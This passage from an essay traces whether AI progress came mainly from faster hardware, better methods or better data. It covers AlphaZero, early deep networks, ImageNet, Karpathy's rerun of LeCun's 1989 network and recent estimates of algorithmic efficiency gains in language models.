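AlphaZero, which Google's AI laboratory DeepMind presented in December 2017, extended this approach to the whole game. Its programmers gave it the rules but no human games, openings or evaluation function. A neural network took a position as input and estimated who would win and which moves were worth searching. A search used these estimates to choose a move, usually a better one than the network alone would have produced. After each game, training adjusted the network to better match the search's choice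 of moves and the result of the game, so the next search started from better estimates.

AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself in nine hours. In a match of 100 games against Stockfish 8, it won 28 and drew the rest. Critics objected that the conditions had handicapped Stockfish, so DeepMind arranged a longer match under more normal conditions. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost six, a lead of about 52 Elo points. It examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million, but AlphaZero did far more arithmetic for each position.

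AlphaZero relied on stored knowledge, although it is often cited as a program that did without it. It used no human knowledge, but its network contained millions of values that training had kept because they predicted moves and results well. This was also tested knowledge, produced by the computing power spent on self-play, and it allowed AlphaZero to play better than Stockfish while examining a thousandth as many positions.

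AlphaZero could generate as many correct examples as it had time for, because the rules of chess are short, a computer can apply them without error, and every game ends in a definite result. Lenat could not have produced Cyc's facts about water and money in this way, because no short list of rules implies them.

Using such knowledge takes far less computing power than producing it. Hippke estimates that Leela Chess Zero, a public program built on AlphaZero's method, would reach a rating of about 3,000 on a 200-MHz Pentium from the mid-1990s, if the network fitted in its memory. Stockfish 8 would need half as much computing power to play that well. But AlphaZero produced its training games on 5,000 of Google's specialised processors, each capable of up to 92 trillion simple operations a second. At Moravec's figure of a trillion calculations a second, one of the largest supercomputers of 1998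 would have needed more than 400 years to perform as many operations as those processors could in nine hours.

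## Neural networks: old methods on faster machines, and what came after

AlphaZero's network learned by back-propagation, a training method that several research groups had worked out by the mid-1980s. Each connection between a neural network's units has a strength, or weight. After an example passes through the network, back-propagation compares the output with the correct answer, works back through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight a little to reduce that error. In the 1980s the method disappointed its supporters because networks with many layers were very hard to train. From about 2010 it produced the best programs for recognising speech and pictures. If faster computers had been the only change in between, neural networks would be Moravec's best evidence.

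### A plain network on a graphics card

In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues asked whether deep networks were unable to learn by back-propagation alone or needed more training. They used MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. The best programs for recognising these digits had become steadily more complicated, combining specialised network designs with extra stages of training.

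Their own networks were plain, with every unit in one layer connected to every unit in the next. The best had five hidden layers and 12.1 million weights. They trained it for 114.5 hours on a graphics card, which ran back-propagation 40 times faster than a standard processor. The trained network misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, or 0.35 per cent, compared with 0.39 and 0.40 per cent for the best earlier programs. A difference of four or five digits could easily be due to chance, but the plain network had at least matched the more complicated methods.

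Without the graphics card, the training would have taken more than six months. Cireşan and colleagues estimated that processors were at least twenty times slower when researchers first tried such networks on MNIST in the 1990s, so the same run would have taken ten years then. A 1-MIPS computer would have needed over thirty years for the 10¹⁵ weight adjustments alone, even at one instruction each. The smallest plain network they tried, with 1.3 million weights, trained in about a fifth of the time but made 49 mistakes.

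They concluded that hardware progress "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software". Jürgen Schmidhuber, a member of the team, repeated the point in *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013), crediting the record mainly to the fast graphics card. But the training also used a method of warping images that had been published only in 2003. Before each pass through the digits, the program rotated, stretched and warped every image slightly to imitate the unsteadiness of a hand, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. The team considered the warping essential to training so many weights on 60,000 digits, but did not report how the network performed without it.

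### ImageNet

Photographs are much harder to recognise than single digits. In 2012, a competition result converted most vision researchers to neural networks. The competition was based on ImageNet, a collection of more than 15 million photographs that people recruited online had sorted into about 22,000 categories. Programs learned from 1.2 million of these pictures, then had five guesses at which of 1,000 categories each new picture belonged to. A network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto failed on 15.3 per cent of the new pictures, compared with 26.2 per cent for the next-best entry.

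*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes the Toronto network. A convolutional network applies the same small detector, such as one for edges, at every position in the picture, so it needs far fewer weights than a network with a separate detector for each position. Yann LeCun had trained such networks by back-propagation in the 1980s. The Toronto network had 60 million weights and took five to six days to train on two graphics cards. Its training required roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which would take a 1-MIPS computer more than 10,000 years. LeCun titled a slide in his 2019 talk *Deep Learning Hardware* "The History of Neural Nets is Inextricable from Hardware".

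The Toronto group had also changed the method. Older units passed their total input through an S-shaped curve, which is almost flat for large values and so slows learning. The new units output the total if it is positive and zero otherwise, and networks using them learned several times faster. The group wrote that it could not have experimented with such large networks using the old units. It also used dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in some layers at each training step, so that no unit can depend on particular others. Without dropout, the network tended to memorise its training pictures instead of learning what they had in common.

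Another new rule, which adjusted each unit's output based on its neighbours' outputs, cut the error rate by 1.2 percentage points on an earlier year's pictures. Using a second graphics card to double the number of detectors cut it by the same amount. A training set this large was also new, since earlier collections of labelled images had held only tens of thousands. The 2012 result therefore doesn't isolate the effect of hardware, although the group expected further improvement just from waiting for faster graphics cards and bigger datasets.

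When the paper was reprinted in 2017, the three men wrote in a new prologue that deep networks had needed "far more labeled data and hugely more computation" than the 1980s could offer. Hinton has said in lectures that the labelled datasets were thousands of times too small and the computers millions of times too slow, but also that researchers had chosen the starting weights badly and used the wrong kind of unit. Researchers could have corrected those last two mistakes in 1986 with a few lines of code.

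### The 1989 network, rerun

In 2022 Andrej Karpathy tested how much such corrections would have helped. He rebuilt a convolutional network that LeCun and colleagues had trained in 1989 to read handwritten zip codes. It had only 9,760 weights. The original images seem to be lost, so he shrank digits from MNIST to the same size, using 7,291 for training and 2,007 for testing.

LeCun's group had needed three days to train the network on a Sun workstation. Karpathy's laptop took about 90 seconds, which was nearly 3,000 times faster. The rebuilt network made 82 mistakes, fewer than the original's 102, probably because the digits and some details of the training differed. The extra speed did not improve accuracy. Karpathy then added newer methods one at a time, and separately tried a larger training set.

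| Version of the network | Mistakes on 2,007 digits |
|---|---|
| 1989 methods | 82 |
| Newer formula for measuring errors in training | 87 |
| Also a newer rule for adjusting weights | 72 |
| Also training images shifted by up to one pixel | 43 |
| Also dropout and the newer kind of unit | 32 |
| 1989 methods, 50,000 training images | 54 |
| Newer methods, 50,000 training images | 24 |

The newer methods removed about 60 per cent of the mistakes but made training take about four times as long. On the 1989 workstation, training would have taken twelve days instead of three, so LeCun's group could have built a much better reader of zip codes on the computer they had. This supports McCarthy's view. Karpathy's larger training set removed a third of the mistakes with the old methods, but it would have been harder to use in 1989, even if somebody had labelled the images. He went through the 50,000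 images a hundred times, which is thirty times as many presentations as in the original training and would have taken the workstation about three months.

The newer methods account for 66 to 77 per cent of the total improvement from 82 mistakes to 24 on a logarithmic scale, depending on whether the data or the methods come first. Karpathy checked each change against the test digits, which probably makes the methods look slightly better than they are.

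Karpathy soon ran out of improvements that needed little extra computing. Many later inventions help only in much larger networks, and he thought further large gains would have required a bigger network and a bigger computer. The new kind of unit that was so important in 2012 made little difference when he put it into the 1989 network without dropout, so a researcher who had tried it at the time would probably have given it up. Karpathy knew what to try because others had spent 33 years experimenting, mostly on faster machines than LeCun's.

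### Measuring a better way to learn

For today's larger networks, researchers usually express the value of a new training method as a "compute-equivalent gain", the factor by which it reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If a language model needs 10²⁰ FLOP of training to reach a certain score and a new method reaches it with 2.5 × 10¹⁹, the gain is 4. A company that still uses 10²⁰ FLOP can then match the performance the old method would reach with 4 × 10²⁰.

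*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* applied this idea to the ImageNet winner of 2012. By 2019, other networks could match its accuracy with 44 times less computation. Efficiency had improved about 1.7-fold a year, only slightly faster than the speed of hardware that doubles every eighteen months. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu used a larger set of image-recognition programs and estimated that the computation needed was halving every nine months, a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency each year.

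Estimates for language models are higher and less certain. Anson Ho, who worked on several of them, reviews the evidence in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho and colleagues estimated about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and two colleagues also estimated threefold, Ho and others at Epoch AI estimated sixfold with their main method, and Aaron Scher estimated 16- to 60-fold in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

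| Estimate | Subject | Gain per year | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022 | Image recognition | 2.5 | 1.4 to 8 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Language, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Language | 3 | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Language | 6 | 2 to 50 |
| Scher, 2025 | Language, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 | 2 to 200, around an overall guess of 20 |

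### Why the estimates differ

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The 2024 study covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Scher includes later stages, such as practice at solving problems, and covers a more recent period. He also measures how quickly other developers catch up. Once a model reaches some level of ability, he looks for later models that reach it with less computation and fits a line through the most efficient ones.

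This approach overestimates progress if the first model to reach a given level of performance was inefficient. If that model used ten times more computation than the methods of its day required, the next efficient model will appear to show tenfold progress. In a comment on *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a copy of Scher's article, a reader argues that two such inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, account for most of his result. The reader expects that removing them would bring it close to earlier estimates.

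Few models can be compared, also because companies often keep secret how much computation they use. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training computation. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, in a year. Ho gives this as an example of a result nobody should believe. Estimating the rate statistically from many models at once avoids such results but requires stronger assumptions. Ho's 2024 study assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill has argued that, because of this assumption, Ho's estimate could be as much as nine times the true rate.

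Ho's best guess for all stages of training is a tenfold gain a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. But he finds tenfold hard to reconcile with how models are built. It implies a gain of about a millionfold between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which appeared almost six years apart, and their designs don't differ enough to make that plausible. Something must be inflating the measured gain, and he suggests it could be better training data or improvements whose benefits grow with scale.

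### Two changes that gain from scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested the effect of scale by experiment. Before 2017, most neural networks for language were LSTMs, which read a text one word at a time and carry forward a running summary. Transformers, which Google researchers introduced that year, compare each word directly with the words before it and can process a whole passage at once in training. Gundlach's team trained both kinds at several sizes, up to 29 million weights. They also trained a transformer without most of the refinements that developers had added since 2017.

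The refinements achieved little, as most changes that the team tested one at a time improved training efficiency less than twofold. All of them together, including the switch from an LSTM, gave a 7.9-fold gain for small networks. The separate gains multiply to 21.7, so the effects of several changes evidently overlap.

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, however, grew with the computing power used. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one.

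The team identified one other large scale-dependent change, a new balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. Training takes about

6 × number of weights × number of words or word pieces

With a fixed amount of computation, a larger model has to learn from less text. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI recommended using most of any increase in computation to enlarge the model. Under their rule, 100 times the computation calls for a model about 29 times larger and only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that both should grow equally, tenfold each in this example. The two rules agree for small models, where the OpenAI researchers had tested theirs, but differ for larger ones.

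Gundlach and colleagues extended their results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 | 72% |
| New balance of model size and text | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88 per cent of the gain. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. Better data or the many small improvements the team did not test may account for the difference.

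The figure of 352 depends on extending the LSTM curve more than 100,000-fold, because the experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI gives the transformer's measured gain as 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶, so each tenfold increase in computation multiplied the gain by about 2.6. At that rate, the gain would reach roughly 5,800 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, but with a multiplier of 2.3 it would reach only 2,800. Developers have also spent years learning to train large transformers well and have not put the same effort into large LSTMs, which may exaggerate the gap. The team found that the two changes would still get most of the credit even if the difference between the slopes were wrong by a quarter.

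If the transformer's advantage keeps shrinking by a factor of 2.6 with each tenfold reduction in compute, it disappears near 10¹³ FLOP, which a 1-MIPS computer would need at least four months to perform. This extrapolation is no more reliable than the other, but it suggests that a 1980s researcher given the transformer's design would have seen little reason to use it.

### The same inventions, different credit

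Steven Byrnes illustrates the difficulty with a thought experiment in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Suppose developers switch from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then change only the size of their models. If the transformer's advantage over an LSTM is ten times greater at the scale of 2025 than at the scale of 2018, the usual measurement would show a further tenfold gain from algorithms over those years, even though the algorithms had not changed.

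The logarithmic rule cannot settle how much credit algorithms deserve, because their share depends on the scale at which their gains are measured. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the computation used to train language models grew by about seven factors of ten over the decade that Ho's team studied. Algorithms add another 3.5 factors of ten when measured at the scale of 2023, which gives them 34 per cent of the credit. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, their gain is only about 20-fold, or 1.3 factors of ten, and their share falls to 16 per cent. That gain is also smaller than ten years of Moore's law, which the team puts at 32-fold. The number field sieve's advantage over older methods likewise depends on the size of the task.

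The answer also depends on which old method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers with mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each word. The efficiency of these models relative to an LSTM grows by 63 per cent a year, but they are always about twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so the growth rate on that comparison is zero.

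Byrnes estimates that, apart from the transformer and the new balance, changes to the core learning method since 2018 have made training less than ten times more efficient, or about 30 per cent a year. He says he has never trained a language model, and his estimate relies heavily on the work of Gundlach and colleagues. It is far below the fourfold yearly gain that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025. Byrnes suspects that Amodei counted some hardware gains as algorithmic. Suppose a company buys more chips, but the connections between them cannot keep up, so the chips run at 40 per cent of capacity instead of 60. Its engineers then rewrite the software to get back to 60. If the company counts the new chips at full value and also reports a 1.5-fold gain from software, it has counted the same improvement twice.

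Byrnes also excludes some changes that he thinks can't be measured as efficiency, such as training a model with rewards for correct solutions. A reader objects in a comment on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* that a small model with this training can match a larger one without it, so the training does save computation. The objection is reasonable, but on some of the hardest mathematics a model without this training may never catch up at any size, in which case the gain has no finite value.

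### Better data

If the learning method has improved so little, better training data may explain much of the progress that added computing power does not. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* relays Beren Millidge's objection to calling that remainder "algorithmic progress". Developers once trained models on lightly filtered web pages. They now filter those pages carefully, pay experts to write examples, and use existing models to generate training text for new ones.

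Byrnes's breakdown of Nanochat gives data the largest share. This is the program that matches GPT-2 at about a six-hundredth of the cost. He guesses that cheaper hardware supplied a factor of 6, a better learning method 5, software better suited to the chips 2.5, and better data 8:

6 × 5 × 2.5 × 8 = 600.

On a logarithmic scale, data gets 33 per cent of the credit, hardware 28, the learning method 25 and the tuned software 14. GPT-2 learned from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and Nanochat from FineWeb-Edu, a far more carefully selected collection of educational pages. The factors are guesses he chose to show that his account was consistent, so they aren't evidence for it.

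Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured the two effects directly. They took one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained many combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy sets of questions. The gain was 12-fold from switching the 2019 text for the 2025 text, and 3.7-fold from switching the 2019 recipe for the 2025 recipe.

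Together the two changes gave less than these figures suggest. Patel and Han report a joint gain of 1.57-fold a year, which compounds to about 15-fold over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 12 and 3.7 gives 44. If the data improve first, they supply a factor of 12 and the new recipe adds only 1.25. If the recipe improves first, it supplies 3.7 and the data add about 4. On a logarithmic scale, the data therefore account for 92 per cent of the joint gain in the first case and 52 per cent in the second, which is more than the recipe in both.

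The result may not hold for the largest models. Patel and Han point out that a small model needs carefully chosen data because it can store so little, while a large one may benefit from almost any data. They also think better recipes helped mainly by making large training runs possible, because they kept the runs from breaking down or running out of memory. Small experiments do not measure this benefit. What counts as better data also depends on the test. The Pile, a collection that includes computer code, patents and medical papers, did worse than the older collection of pages linked from Reddit, probably because the test questions were in ordinary English prose.

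Generated data make gains in efficiency harder to measure, because the model that generates the data also had to be trained. DistilBERT, an early example of a small model trained to imitate a larger one, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's ability and took about 3 per cent as much computation to train. This is a 33-fold saving only if the larger model already exists, since training both took 103 per cent. Such imitation reduces the computation needed for later models, but not the computation needed to reach a level of ability for the first time. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, reports that the cost of running a model of fixed quality falls about threefold a year even after allowing for cheaper hardware. Byrnes thinks imitation is the main reason.

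Lenat and Feigenbaum's explanation now seems more plausible. Programs improved a great deal when people supplied them with better knowledge, and the choice of text now matters at least as much as most changes to the network. But people improved the data largely by training models on different selections of text and keeping those that worked, and gaining knowledge this way takes a great deal of computing.

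### Bigger runs and bigger experiments

The computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, according to an estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite. If a dollar buys 30 per cent more FLOP each year, a figure Byrnes takes from Epoch AI, then spending on a single training run has grown about 3.2-fold a year (4.1 ÷ 1.3). Growth in computation since about 2010 has therefore come more from larger budgets than from cheaper hardware. In the earlier period that Moravec described, falling budgets cancelled out the improvement in hardware.

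More computing power also helps researchers find out which ideas work, as Moravec argued in 1976. OpenAI's rule for balancing model size against the amount of training text went uncorrected for two years. Byrnes suggests that the mistake made little difference until models became very large, and that finding it required many expensive training runs. Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has said that many ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale. Researchers may just as often make the opposite mistake, rejecting a method that does badly in a small test but might have won in a large one. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that attempts to restrain algorithmic progress would probably fail unless they also limited computing power.

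New methods still matter. Ho observes that models improved over the year before he wrote although their training computation grew little. He thinks better data explain this more easily than scale-dependent improvements do. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures of ability and attributes it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Ho and a colleague estimated that the first reasoning models improved results on science and mathematics tests about as much as a tenfold increase in training computation would have, though they used more computation for every answer. Developers could have thought of the method years earlier, but Ho considers it plausible that trying it on a model as small as GPT-2 would have wasted time.
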